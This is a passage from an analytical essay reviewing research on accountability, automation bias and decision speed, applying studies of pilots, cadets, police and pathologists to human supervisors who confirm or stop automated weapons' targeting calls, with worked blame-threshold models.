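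The survey cannot show that conflict made agency heads more thorough. Larger agencies and those with regulatory tasks reported more conflict, and the heads were describing their own habits. Schillemans and colleagues adjusted for differences between countries and types of agency, but acknowledged that thoroughness might lead to conflict instead, or that each might lead to the other.

A supervisor with two minutes to decide cannot call another meeting to resolve conflicting demands, as an agency head can, and trying to satisfy everybody could lead to decision inertia. Referring the decision upwards makes sense if a senior officer has better information. If the supervisor does it only to avoid blame, it uses up time that could have been spent checking the target, and under a stop arrangement the weapon may fire before the officers finish conferring.

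### Two commanders

None of these experiments involved weapons, so applying the model to a supervisor is an inference. In a hypothetical case, software has marked a lorry as hostile while it drives towards a base. The supervisor has three minutes and must approve any shot. After two minutes, the lorry will pass a second camera, which could show whether it is carrying fighters or families.

If a supervisor knows that the commander wants threats stopped, reasons to fire will come easily to mind when the supervisor imagines explaining the decision. The lorry is fast, it is heading for the gate and the machine has classified it as hostile. Approving the shot after thirty seconds would please the commander and be easy to defend. It would also be premature commitment, because the camera footage could still have changed the supervisor's mind in time.

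If the commander is known to fear civilian deaths, innocent explanations will come to the supervisor more easily. The driver might be lost, or fleeing something. The supervisor holds fire, so any confirmation comes later, which leaves time for the camera footage to help. But a supervisor who settled on "civilians" in the first thirty seconds may explain away a picture of armed men. This supervisor would look patient to an observer, despite having committed as early as the other one. Conformity hastens confirmation under the first commander and delays it under the second, but it could hasten commitment under both.

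When an attack goes ahead unless a supervisor stops it, supervisors have to act only if they want to please a commander who fears civilian deaths. They may then stop the attack within seconds, so that fear leads to the faster visible decision.

Commanders are entitled to set how certain a supervisor must be before firing, and a supervisor who applies that threshold is following orders. Conformity becomes a bias when the commander's wishes change what the supervisor believes is in the lorry. Sometimes those wishes may change only what the supervisor says. Tetlock told Government Executive that people can shift towards an audience's views without noticing, and that in what he called elastic-band shifts they return to their earlier views once the audience has gone. If a supervisor confirms despite private doubts, those doubts may return a minute later, when it is too late to recall the shot.

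One remedy would be for commanders to keep their opinions to themselves. Tetlock recommended research on multiple advocacy, the political scientist Alexander George's scheme for balanced debate among advisers, in which the top leaders' views stay unknown. Commanders' orders inevitably reveal their general priorities, but commanders can avoid saying what they think a particular lorry is before the supervisor has looked at it.

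Even the cautious commander could hasten a shot. A supervisor who reports "hostile" and only then learns that this commander is listening may argue harder for firing, much as Fox and Staw's managers, whose jobs were insecure, stuck to their earlier decision before their board.

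## Do people who must answer for a decision check the machine more?

People often follow a machine's wrong advice even when they have better evidence on the same screen. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes a simplified flight task in which 80 students kept a symbol aligned with a moving target while also watching gauges and a map. Half of the students had an automated aid, which announced when a gauge reading became dangerous or the aircraft passed a marker, and displayed what to do about it. These students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right. Six times, the aid's instruction contradicted the gauges or the map. On average, the students with the aid followed 3.92 of these six instructions, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

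Those were commission errors. The aid also did not flag six events that needed a response, and students who had it missed 2.44 of these on average, while students without an aid missed 0.18. Students with the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with about 84 for students without it.

The students thought the aid was right about 82 per cent of the time, when it was right about 94 per cent, so excessive faith in it doesn't explain these errors well. But those who agreed that it let them off-load responsibility for the gauges and the map made more errors of both kinds. This is only a correlation, though it suggests that accountability might help because people who expect to answer for a result may be less willing to leave it to the machine.

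Ordering people to check did little good. In a second experiment, with 144 students, Skitka told some that they could verify the aid's instructions and others that they must. The rest were also ordered to verify, but were taught that people rely too heavily on such aids and what errors result. Of six wrong instructions, students who were free to check followed 3.84 on average, those ordered to check followed 3.31, and those who also received the training followed 2.59. Only the training made a statistically significant difference. Displaying the word "Verify" beside each instruction did not help, and neither did adding a co-pilot to share the monitoring, although the co-pilots also had arithmetic problems to solve. None of these measures reduced omission errors.

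### Accountable for being right

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) varied what participants in a flight simulation were accountable for. According to *Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023), participants showed less automation bias when they were accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions, but not when they were accountable for response times or the tracking task.

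The difference makes sense because people who must justify their accuracy have a reason to look at the gauges, while people who must justify their speed have a reason to press whichever button the aid recommends. By inference, a weapons crew that expects investigators to ask why it fired has more reason to check whether an aircraft labeled hostile really is than a crew that expects them to ask why it took so long.

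*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* describes an experiment closer to a supervisor's task. Fifty-two students identified targets in a simulated combat search, with an aid that was right either 60 or 80 per cent of the time. Among students who were not accountable, those with the less reliable aid made more identification errors, but this difference disappeared among accountable students. Always following the less reliable aid would mean being wrong in four cases out of ten, so the accountable students presumably relied more on their own eyes.

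Armed forces would probably not field software that was wrong so often, but better software may be harder to supervise. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review which found that people made more automation errors with aids that were constantly accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied. A supervisor who has seen the software correctly identify two hundred hostile targets in a row has had little practice at catching a mistake.

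Professional pilots responded differently from students. In one simulator study, pilots of aircraft with computerised cockpits flew scenarios in which they could make commission and omission errors. Making them accountable had no significant effect on their performance. But pilots who said they had felt accountable for their performance and for how they used the automation checked it against other instruments more often and made fewer errors. Burdick, Skitka and colleagues (1996), in *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias*, also found, in two groups of people in a simulated cockpit, that those who saw themselves as accountable were less prone to automation bias.

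One likely reason for the difference is that pilots already answer for their flying. Examiners test them regularly and investigators look into their mistakes, so an experimenter's demand for an explanation adds little. That demand may be the only accountability a student in an experiment faces. Supervisors of weapons are more like the pilots in this respect.

The link between felt accountability and checking also has more than one possible explanation, because pilots were not randomly assigned to feel accountable. Conscientious pilots may both feel more accountable and check more, without the feeling causing the checking. Pilots who thought they had flown well may also have been more willing to say they had held themselves accountable.

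When the pilots explained their decisions, they also tended to "remember" cues that they would have expected to see but that had not been there. After a shooting, a crew could likewise be honestly mistaken about what it had checked, so investigators would need the system's logs as well as the crew's account.

Experimenters who make people accountable are often in the room, and their presence may add to the pressure. Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, tried to make people accountable without an experimenter present. Forty people played a computer simulation with an automated partner. Half expected an interview afterwards, and the other half believed that nobody was collecting data. The two groups differed in how many resources they shared with the partner and in the scores that they and the partner achieved, but not significantly in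 how prepared they felt to justify their decisions. This makes it less certain that accountability caused the differences. Most accountability experiments are also short, as Wilkins points out, so nobody knows whether the effect would last through a night watch.

### Reminders and rewards

Organisations that use automated advice often remind people that the final decision is theirs. Kupfer and colleagues tested such a reminder with people selecting job applicants using an AI's recommendations. Some read that the system could make errors, some read that they were responsible for the decision, and some read only general information. The warning about errors led people to check more thoroughly, but the reminder of responsibility did not. People who checked more also chose more suitable applicants.

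Kupfer and colleagues reminded participants that the decision was theirs, which is weaker than making them expect to defend it to someone in person. Their result therefore does not contradict the flight experiment of 2000, but it suggests that stating in a manual that the operator remains responsible will not make operators check more.

Perhaps participants in experiments have too little reason to care. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine recruited online workers, who had no stake in the task and earned more by finishing quickly. All four that found no bias tested experts on tasks that fitted their work.

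But paying people to be accurate does not seem to be enough. *Bias in the Loop* reports an experiment in which 2,784 people checked figures that an AI had extracted from companies' greenhouse gas reports. Offering a bonus for accuracy made no meaningful difference. People flagged fewer errors and accepted more wrong figures when they had the small extra task of typing in the correct figure for each error they flagged. People who were sceptical of AI caught more of its errors than people who liked it.

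A weapons console would impose similar extra typing if confirming a hostile call took one button and rejecting it required a written reason. The extra work of disagreeing with the machine could make supervisors accept more wrong calls, even though the written reasons would create a record for investigators and so might seem to increase accountability. However, nobody in this experiment was writing for an investigator.

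### Checking more or rejecting more

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines appropriate reliance on AI as distinguishing its correct advice from its incorrect advice and acting on the difference. Accepting incorrect advice is over-reliance, and rejecting correct advice is under-reliance. This standard is better than counting only how often people follow wrong advice, because that count doesn't separate people who check the advice carefully from those who reject it whether or not it is correct.

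Suppose, with invented numbers, that software makes 100 hostile calls and 90 of them are right. The table shows how three supervisors might respond.

| What the supervisor does | Wrong calls confirmed | Right calls rejected |
|---|---:|---:|
| Confirms every call | 10 | 0 |
| Rejects one call in five at random | 8 | 18 |
| Checks every call against other evidence | 2 | 3 |

Rejecting calls at random makes the supervisor look slightly less biased towards the machine, at the cost of 18 real threats.

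The flight experiment of 2000 provides some evidence that accountability makes people actually check the machine. According to Wilkins, accountability reduced omission errors as well as commission errors. People can avoid a commission error just by distrusting the aid's advice, but when the aid misses an event, they have to notice it themselves. The pilots who felt accountable also double-checked more, rather than only disagreeing more.

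The checks in these experiments were unusually easy, though. Skitka's students could glance at a gauge that they knew was always right, while a supervisor has to rely on sources that can be wrong. An unanswered IFF query may mean an enemy or a broken transponder, and another unit's radar picture can be mistaken. Accountability may make a supervisor want to check, but it doesn't provide more reliable information to check against.

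Accountability can also change how much people use a machine without making them better at spotting its errors. The workers who used an AI less because evaluators could see their use of it also performed worse, so they must have rejected a lot of good advice.

Accountability can also lead people to check a machine less if their audience likes the machine. *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions* (Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla) suggests that managers who must account for a decision may consider how much their audience will value an algorithm's advice. *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?* (Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues) describes "moral buffering", in which people defer to a system because they can then share the guilt for a bad outcome with it or with whoever authorised its use. Supervisors who expect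 more blame for overriding a machine than for following it would have a further reason to defer.

### Cadets identifying aircraft

Kahn and colleagues tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 young people from nine countries, all with some university education, who had done the same task in 2022. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. They then usually received a recommendation from what they believed was an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The experimenters randomly varied whether the recommendation was right. They also varied whether they described its source as thoroughly tested or still being tested.

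In the easier rounds, where participants could see enough to work out the answer, cadets switched to a wrong AI recommendation in 3.9 per cent of trials and the public in 9.0 per cent. These percentages include trials in which the AI was right, so they understate how often participants switched when its advice was wrong. In trials where the AI was wrong, the rates were 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public, after adjustment for differences such as age and skill at the task.

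Kahn and colleagues also recorded cadets as rejecting correct AI advice in 44.4 per cent of trials, and the public in 45.1 per cent. They counted people as rejecting advice if they did not switch, which seems to include people who had already given the right answer, so the figures probably don't show widespread distrust of the AI. With 236 cadets, five easy rounds each and AI advice in four of the nine conditions, one would expect about 524 AI-advised trials. The cadet percentage is based on 516, so it appears to cover nearly all of those trials and not only the disagreements. Cadets had identified 77 per cent of the practice aircraft correctly, so in most of these "rejections" they probably had no wrong answer to change.

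The study did not manipulate accountability, so it cannot show whether having to justify an answer would have made anyone check more. It also does not establish why the cadets did better. Kahn and colleagues think that military education and training with AI may have helped. Another possible reason is that the cadets were much better at the task. The public got only 52 per cent of the practice aircraft right, hardly better than guessing, so they had good reason to take advice. The gap between the groups remained after adjustment for practice scores, but the groups differed in other ways too, and they were surveyed three years apart. Cadets might also feel accountable because they expect to use such systems in combat, as the better pilots felt accountable in the simulator, but the experiment did not measure this.

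Cadets switched in 8.5 per cent of trials when the source was described as well tested and in 4.6 per cent when it was not, while the public hardly responded to the difference. Giving more weight to a well-tested source would be sensible in real life, but in the experiment the source described that way was no more likely to be right, so the cadets were trusting a description instead of checking the aircraft more carefully.

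### Gunners and cameras

The Australian Army funded a simulation of decisions about whether to shoot. In *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues asked 81 trainee officers to act as gunners operating a remote weapon to protect teammates on a reconnaissance mission. In each clip of about twenty seconds, a stranger appeared and produced either a weapon or a harmless object, such as a camera or phone. The gunners could fire only after positively identifying hostile intent. Some clips had labels like those image-recognition software produces, and some of these labels were wrong.

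The labels made no significant difference to whether the gunners decided correctly. The experimenters suspected that the first 54 participants had seen the objects too clearly to need help, so they darkened and blurred the clips for the other 27. The labels still had no significant effect, though with so few participants a moderate effect could have gone unnoticed.

Dobos and colleagues suggest that the gunners relied on what they saw, perhaps because the briefing had warned them that labels could be wrong. In Skitka's and Kupfer's experiments, warnings about errors made people check more. Here the warning may have made the gunners ignore all the labels, including the correct ones.

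The gunners needed the help in one scene, where the stranger carried either a rifle or an unusually shaped camera. For a stranger in military clothing with an incorrect label, the estimated chance of a correct decision in the clear clips was about 94 per cent with the rifle and 32 per cent with the camera. In the blurred clips the figures were 87 and 20 per cent. By these estimates, most gunners would have shot the stranger with the camera, and correct labels did not significantly improve their decisions.

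Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the gunners tended to hesitate before firing. They report that in the clear clips 96.1 per cent of decisions were correct when holding fire was right, against 68.9 per cent when shooting was right. This is hard to reconcile with the results for the camera. The figures make more sense if 96.1 per cent of the gunners' decisions to hold fire were correct, but only 68.9 per cent of their decisions to shoot were. Nearly a third of the shots would then have been mistakes, and the gunners would have fired too readily.

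This simulation did not manipulate accountability either, but it and the West Point study show that people do not always follow a machine as readily as Skitka's students did. Those students had to keep working a joystick, so every look at the gauges took attention away from that task. The gunners had only the stranger to watch, and the cadets had committed to an answer before they saw any advice. A supervisor who is following twenty tracks and sees the machine's hostile call before forming a judgment is probably closer to the students.

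### Advice under time pressure

Pathologists estimate what percentage of the cells in a tissue sample are cancerous, which makes it possible to measure how far an AI's advice moves them. A common measure is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a supervisor thinks a track is 40 per cent likely to be hostile, the software estimates 80 per cent, and the supervisor settles on 60. The supervisor has moved halfway towards the software's estimate, so the weight given to the advice is 0.5. A weight of 0 means ignoring the advice and a weight of 1 means adopting it. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) note in *Stuck on Suggestions* that people typically move about 30 per cent of the way towards advice, and that moving halfway is generally reasonable if the advice is well intentioned and independent of one's own estimate.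 Moving towards the machine's estimate is therefore not a bias in itself, but it is a problem when people move just as far towards bad advice.

Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 trained pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate shown. Half the images in each round had a time limit. The AI improved the experts' accuracy overall, but in about 7 per cent of cases an expert who had been right without the AI accepted its wrong suggestion. Some of these reversals may reflect ordinary variation between two readings of the same image.

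Time pressure did not make such reversals more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger. Using a related statistical model, Rosbach and colleagues found that the AI's estimate influenced the final answer almost as much as the expert's own earlier estimate did, and that its influence grew when time was short. More experienced experts relied less on the AI. Some earlier studies found that time pressure increased reliance on automation and others found that it reduced it, so the effect probably depends on the task.

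The experiment did not vary accountability. In Kruglanski and Freund's experiments, fear of evaluation weakened anchoring and haste strengthened it, but the anchors were numbers in a probability problem. No one has tested whether the prospect of an inquiry would reduce the influence of a machine's advice on someone with ten seconds to decide. Supervisors may also be more susceptible to that influence than the pathologists were, because the pathologists had judged every image themselves before they saw the AI's assessment.

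## Does expecting to be questioned make people slower to shoot?

Most research on this question measures how often people shoot or use force, not how long they take to decide. People who shoot less often may be taking longer to decide, or they may be deciding just as quickly not to shoot.

Two Israeli experiments come closest to a supervisor's decision. From September 2015, Palestinians, most of them acting alone, attacked Israeli soldiers and civilians almost daily for several months, often with knives. At the height of these attacks, Schori-Eyal, Sobol-Sarag and colleagues gave 73 Jewish Israeli students eight short descriptions of suspects, based on real events (*Shamed If You Do, Shamed If You Do Not*, 2022). Most were ambiguous, and some contained more signs of an attack than others. For each, the students answered yes or no to whether somebody should shoot the suspect with intent to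 kill. Some students, chosen at random, expected another researcher to interview them afterwards about their reasons, while the rest expected to stay anonymous.

The students who expected an interview chose to shoot less often, but it is hard to say by how much. Schori-Eyal and colleagues report about one fewer shot out of eight, but this seems to be the estimate for a student who scored zero for expected shame, on a scale that started at one. Their other figures imply about a quarter of a shot fewer for a student who expected an average amount of shame, and a little over half a shot fewer for one who expected little.

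A day or two earlier, the students had rated how much shame and guilt they would feel if an attempt to stop an attack accidentally harmed uninvolved civilians. The prospect of an interview made a clear difference only to those who expected little shame. Schori-Eyal and colleagues suggest that shame works like internalised accountability. People who worry about how a bystander's death would make their group look already feel judged, so an interviewer adds nothing. Among the anonymous students, those who expected more shame were more cautious, which fits this idea. Expected guilt had no such effect, perhaps because guilt is about having done wrong, while shame is more about how others see it.

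Another explanation is that most of the students rarely chose to shoot, so those who expected a lot of shame may have had little room to become more cautious.

The second experiment involved 157 serving soldiers and officers, most of whom the researchers approached on trains to their bases. Some wrote about two recent occasions when the army had debriefed them, and the others about two when they had exercised. Everyone then read military versions of the eight descriptions and decided whether they themselves should shoot.

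Recalling debriefings made no significant difference to the soldiers' caution overall. Those who expected little shame again shot less after recalling them, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.07, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference this large about 7 times in 100). Those who expected more shame shot slightly more, but chance could easily explain the increase.

The soldiers expected less shame than the students, averaging 2.3 against 3.8 if both groups used the same six-point scale. If low shame leaves room for accountability to work, the effect should have been larger among the soldiers. It was not, and a likely reason is that they only remembered being questioned in the past, and nobody told them they would have to explain these answers. In a further study, Schori-Eyal and colleagues asked people to read about the benefits of accountability in organisations, but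 this did not make them feel accountable.

The soldiers had also heard conflicting messages about what their superiors wanted. Senior politicians were urging them to shoot without hesitation, while the chief of the general staff said he did not want a soldier to "empty a magazine on a girl holding scissors". Soldiers whose last debriefing had criticised them for reacting slowly would have had little reason to shoot less after remembering it.

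### One attacker among eight

Shooting less often is an improvement only if the people spared were harmless. Schori-Eyal and colleagues scored caution with a standard formula from the study of detection:

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Here z converts a rate into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, so that 50 per cent becomes 0, 90 per cent becomes 1.28 and 10 per cent becomes −1.28. A higher c means more reluctance to shoot. A different formula measures how well somebody distinguishes attackers from bystanders:

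d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Suppose one guard shoots 90 per cent of attackers and 40 per cent of bystanders, while another shoots 60 per cent of attackers and 10 per cent of bystanders. The second guard shoots fewer people of both kinds, with a caution score of +0.51 against the first guard's −0.51. But d′ is 1.53 for both, so they are equally good at telling who is dangerous.

The Israeli experiments could measure only the first of these. Of the eight suspects, the researchers counted only the one with the most evidence against them as a real attacker, and treated a decision to shoot any of the others as a false alarm. One attacker is too few to estimate anyone's hit rate, and a student who never chose to shoot would have been right seven times out of eight. Schori-Eyal and colleagues note that counting the suspects differently would not have changed their results, because it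 would have shifted everyone's score together. This also means the results do not depend on which suspects were dangerous.

The accountable students may have demanded more certainty before shooting, or the same facts may have seemed less threatening to them. Neither explanation would show that they had avoided premature commitment, because no student could look for evidence beyond what each description contained.

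### Commanders who put off deciding

People who fear being blamed for a decision may avoid making one. *How Uncertainty and Accountability can Derail Strategic 'Save Life' Decisions in Counter-Terrorism* (van den Heuvel, Alison and Crego, 2012) studied teams of police officers in simulated terrorist incidents. It compared the officers' choices with those of experts who had considered the same incidents without the noise and time pressure.

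A minority of the officers failed to take decisions that could have saved lives. Some made no decision, and others delayed when they shouldn't have, insisting that another agency should decide or that the matter could wait. van den Heuvel and colleagues attributed this to a combination of uncertainty, pressure from accountability, a culture of blame in the police and a lack of policy for such incidents. They described what happened in the exercises without comparing accountable officers with unaccountable ones, so we can't tell from their study how much each factor contributed.

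An officer who puts off a decision stops working on it for a while, whereas one in decision inertia keeps deliberating. People waiting for an order may not be able to tell which is happening.

Deadlines may make inertia less likely. *Offence or Defence?*, a study of the British emergency services, describes an earlier exercise in which Alison and colleagues simulated the response to a major aeroplane crash. When a task lacked clear direction and a time limit and involved more than one service, the teams concentrated on gathering information within their own service instead of working with the others and acting. By analogy, a crew with a missile approaching has a deadline, but a supervisor watching a suspicious building through a drone's camera may have none and could keep asking for another look.

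*Offence or Defence?* is one of the few studies that timed decisions. Fifty police, fire and ambulance commanders, in 13 teams, responded to a simulated attack by gunmen at a railway station. Teams that mostly pursued positive goals, such as treating patients, recorded their decisions faster early in the incident. Teams that mostly wanted to prevent harm, for example to their own responders, were faster later, when the situation had become more complicated.

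The commanders in the exercise were trying to protect people from gunmen rather than avoid blame, and the exercise did not vary how accountable they were. If fear of blame acts like other goals of avoiding harm, it might slow a supervisor's first decisions and speed up later ones, though the faster decisions in the exercise were not necessarily better.

*Offence or Defence?* also cites a simulated police investigation in which officers who worried about having to answer for poor decisions performed worse and had more trouble separating relevant information from irrelevant. Tetlock and Boettger's accountable students had similar trouble, letting irrelevant facts about tennis and cheerfulness sway their predictions. CREST's *Factors that affect command decision making*, a guide from a British security research centre, warns that commanders who feel accountable may take in too much information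 while trying to protect themselves.

Waring's (2011) doctoral thesis on British police, *An examination of the impact of accountability and blame culture*, helps to explain why accountability doesn't always have this effect. Waring used focus groups, debriefs and questionnaires, and recorded how officers responded to a written scenario and a simulation. The findings suggest that accountability is most likely to help when officers think their organisation supports them and judges them fairly. They then care more about being accurate than about protecting themselves, and stay focused on the incident. Officers who expect blame are more likely to be distracted by the thought of punishment.

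This agrees with Quinn and Schlenker's experiment, in which accountability improved decisions only among people already focused on accuracy. But Waring's conclusion is about how officers see their organisation, which may differ from how it treats them. An armed force could clear almost everyone it investigates and still have crews who expect to be punished, especially if they hear only about the few people who were punished.

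### Inaction under the two arrangements

Officers who did nothing in the counter-terrorism exercises risked leaving people in danger. When the supervisor of a weapon does nothing, the weapon holds fire if it needs approval to shoot, but fires if it is set to shoot unless stopped. None of these studies compared the two arrangements, so applying their findings to either is an inference.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that software identifies 100 aircraft as hostile during a long night. The supervisor handles 80 without trouble but freezes on the 20 hardest cases, ten of which are harmless aircraft. If the weapon needs approval to fire, it engages none of the 20, so the ten real attackers go unopposed and the ten harmless aircraft fly on. If the weapon fires unless somebody stops it, it engages all 20, including the harmless ones.

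The supervisor never reached a view on any of the 20, so somebody reading the log afterwards would be wrong to call the supervisor timid in the first case and trigger-happy in the second. Under the stop arrangement, freezing also means that the machine's label alone determines the outcome in the cases that most need human judgement.

A supervisor who must approve a shot can ask another unit what it sees before deciding. If the weapon will fire unless the supervisor stops it, the supervisor may have to halt the attack first and ask afterwards. Training supervisors to consult a colleague before touching the controls would therefore be sensible when shots need approval, but dangerous when they go ahead by default.

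Fear of blame could make this worse. Many people find harm they allow easier to accept than harm they cause, a tendency psychologists call omission bias. A supervisor with this bias would tend to withhold approval when the weapon needs it to fire, and to let the weapon fire when it doesn't. But someone whose whole job is to stop bad shots might not see failing to stop one as mere inaction, and investigators might not either. Supervisors who dread being asked "why didn't you stop it?" may halt attacks quickly, including justified ones.

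### Patrols with cameras

Body cameras have allowed researchers to test the effect of extra scrutiny on armed police officers. Like supervisors of weapons, these officers already answer for what they do, so a camera trial tests the effect of adding to existing scrutiny.

In *A randomized control trial evaluating the effects of police body-worn cameras*, Yokum, Ravishankar and Coppock randomly assigned cameras to 1,189 of 2,224 officers in Washington, DC, and compared both groups' records over at least seven months. The officers assigned cameras used them, uploading about 665 videos a year each, compared with 14 for the others.

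The officers with cameras recorded an estimated 74 more uses of force per 1,000 officers per year, with a standard error of 87, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 97 fewer to 245 more. Complaints from the public did not change significantly either, and Yokum and colleagues found only small, insignificant effects in each of the city's seven police districts.

The researchers considered several reasons why a real effect might have stayed hidden. About a third of calls brought together officers with and without cameras, so the cameras could have restrained both groups, but neither group's use of force changed noticeably after the cameras arrived. The new cameras might also have added little because members of the public already film the police, but the result was the same at night, when fewer other cameras are likely to be recording.

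Another possible explanation is fear. According to the Star-Advertiser's *Big test of police body cams defies expectations*, Yokum thought it was a lot to expect officers to remember the camera and adjust their behaviour during a frightening encounter. Frightened people tend to fall back on automatic reactions or, at best, on their training. The same may be true of a weapons crew under attack. If so, any benefit of scrutiny would have to come from habits the crew had formed beforehand.

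An earlier trial had raised hopes of a much larger effect. In Rialto, California, in 2012, shifts with cameras had half as many uses of force as shifts without them, according to Inlander's *A Big Test of Police Body Cameras Defies Expectations*. When a trial assigns cameras by shift, the same officer may work with a camera one day and without one the next, and carry habits over. That would normally make the difference look smaller, so it doesn't explain why Rialto's was so large.

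Later evidence is closer to Washington's result. Ariel and colleagues (2016) combined ten trials with 2,122 officers in eight police forces and found no significant overall effect on the use of force, according to CrimeSolutions, a US government database of programme evaluations. Assaults on officers were 14 per cent more frequent, relative to arrests, when cameras were present. Officers may have held back and suspects taken advantage, as critics of scrutiny fear, or officers with video evidence may have reported more of the assaults that happened.

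Jefferys, Crubaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis Findings*, combined 18 studies of attempts to reduce the use of force and complaints. Ten of the studies tested cameras. Force was 11 per cent lower on average after these reforms, but the plausible range was from 25 per cent lower to 5 per cent higher. In the two studies where officers or departments had volunteered, force and complaints together fell by 31 per cent. Jefferys and colleagues suspect that motivation matters, but there were only two such studies, and their results did not differ significantly from those of the others.

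Cameras may reduce force more when officers can't choose what to record. According to the Crime and Justice Research Alliance, a review of 30 studies found that cameras had little effect on most behaviour, but there was some evidence that restricting officers' freedom to switch them on and off reduces force. This makes sense if scrutiny works only when people can't avoid it. A weapon's automatic log would be harder to avoid than a report the supervisor writes afterwards.

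### Hesitation as officers describe it

Police officers often say that scrutiny has made their colleagues hold back. For *Behind the Badge*, Morin, Parker and colleagues (2017) surveyed 7,917 officers in 54 larger American departments in 2016, after a series of widely publicised deaths of Black people in encounters with police. Seventy-two per cent said that colleagues had become less willing to stop and question people who seemed suspicious.

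The survey also asked officers whether others in their department were reluctant to use force even when it was appropriate. PBS reported that 76 per cent said yes, but presented this as reluctance about their own actions. The proportion was 85 per cent in the largest departments and 63 per cent in small ones. Officers may judge their colleagues' hesitation from a few striking stories, so most could report it even if only a few officers had hesitated.

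Stops are the easiest behaviour to compare with what officers say. Lum's *The Impact of Body-Worn Cameras on Officer and Citizen Behaviors*, a presentation of a research review, reports that officers with cameras made about 12 per cent fewer pedestrian stops across four studies and 5 per cent fewer traffic stops across five. Neither difference was statistically significant, so the studies do not clearly show the kind of retreat that officers described, though a modest one remains possible.

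The survey and the trials also concern different kinds of scrutiny. Officers in the survey described the aftermath of deaths that had led to national protests. The trials tested cameras, whose recordings on most days do not lead to a scandal. Officers might take little notice of a camera but still fear that one bad encounter could end their careers. If officers with and without cameras shared that fear equally, the trials would not detect its effect.

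Counts of force also don't measure hesitation within an encounter, because an officer who waits two seconds too long before firing adds one to the total, just as an officer who fires at once does. Most of the recorded force was probably not gunfire, since only 27 per cent of the officers surveyed had ever fired their weapon on duty outside training. The camera trials are therefore good evidence against a large change in how often police use force, but weak evidence about how long officers take to shoot.

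Morin and colleagues found that 56 per cent of officers overall were more concerned that fellow officers would spend too long assessing a situation, while 41 per cent were more concerned that they would act too soon. But 59 per cent of administrators, the senior officers who are likely to review a decision, worried more about officers acting too soon.

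## Does blame for one kind of error change how readily a supervisor confirms?

Reviewers who worry more about one error, as the police administrators did about acting too soon, will probably blame it more heavily than the other. A supervisor who expects this has a reason to demand either more certainty or less before confirming, depending on which error is blamed more.

### Working out the threshold

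Let p be the probability that a target is hostile, F the cost to the supervisor of a wrongful attack, and M the cost to the supervisor of a missed threat. Assume that correct decisions cost nothing. Confirming is a mistake only if the target is harmless, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × F. Refusing is a mistake only if the target is hostile, so its expected cost is p × M. Confirming is cheaper when

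(1 − p) × F < p × M

which rearranges to

p > F / (F + M)

The threshold depends only on the ratio of F to M. If the penalties for the two errors are equal, the threshold is 50 per cent, and it stays there if investigators double both. By this reasoning, harsher scrutiny changes a supervisor's willingness to fire only if it raises the penalty for one error proportionally more than for the other.

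Supervisors are unlikely to do this calculation, and F and M include more than blame. Both also include guilt, and for a crew under attack, M includes their own deaths. The formula is therefore better at predicting whether blame makes a supervisor more or less ready to confirm than at predicting by how much.

Suppose that 5 per cent of tracks are hostile, and that the machine flags 90 per cent of the hostile tracks and 10 per cent of the harmless ones. Out of 10,000 tracks, it flags 450 of the 500 hostile ones and 950 of the 9,500 harmless ones, so only 450 of its 1,400 flags (32 per cent) are right. The machine classifies nine tracks in ten correctly, yet about two in three of its flags are wrong because harmless tracks are so much more common.

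If investigators blame missed threats four times as heavily as wrongful attacks, the threshold for confirming is 1/(1 + 4), or 20 per cent. If they blame wrongful attacks four times as heavily as missed threats, it is 80 per cent. When the probability of a threat lies between these thresholds, the supervisor confirms in the first case and refuses in the second on the same evidence.

### Who would skip a second check?

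Now suppose the supervisor can make a second check that is as accurate as the machine and makes errors independently of it. Of the 1,400 tracks the machine calls hostile, the check would agree on 405 hostile tracks and 95 harmless ones, so agreement raises the probability of hostility to 81 per cent. It would disagree on 45 hostile tracks and 855 harmless ones, so disagreement lowers the probability to 5 per cent. Either supervisor would confirm after agreement and refuse after disagreement.

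The table counts the less-blamed error as one unit of blame and the other as four.

| Policy for the 1,400 calls | Wrongful attacks | Missed threats | Blame if missed threats count four times | Blame if wrongful attacks count four times |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Confirm every call | 950 | 0 | 950 | 3,800 |
| Refuse every call | 0 | 450 | 1,800 | 450 |
| Check, then follow the result | 95 | 45 | 275 | 425 |

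Checking cuts a supervisor's blame from 950 units to 275 if they mainly fear blame for missed threats. A supervisor who mainly fears blame for wrongful attacks could refuse every call and receive 450 units, and checking would reduce that only to 425. If the check takes any real effort, this supervisor will probably skip it and refuse every call. Compared with checking, that would prevent 95 wrongful attacks but let 405 more threats through.

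If blame is slightly more lopsided, the check can no longer change that supervisor's decision. When wrongful attacks count five times as much as missed threats, the supervisor would confirm only if the threat were more than 83 per cent likely to be real, and even a check that agrees with the machine does not make it that likely. Blame for missed threats must be much more lopsided to have the same effect, because a supervisor would confirm against a check that disagreed only if missed threats counted more than 19 times as much as wrongful attacks. Skipping the check would then cause 855 more wrongful attacks and prevent 45 missed threats.

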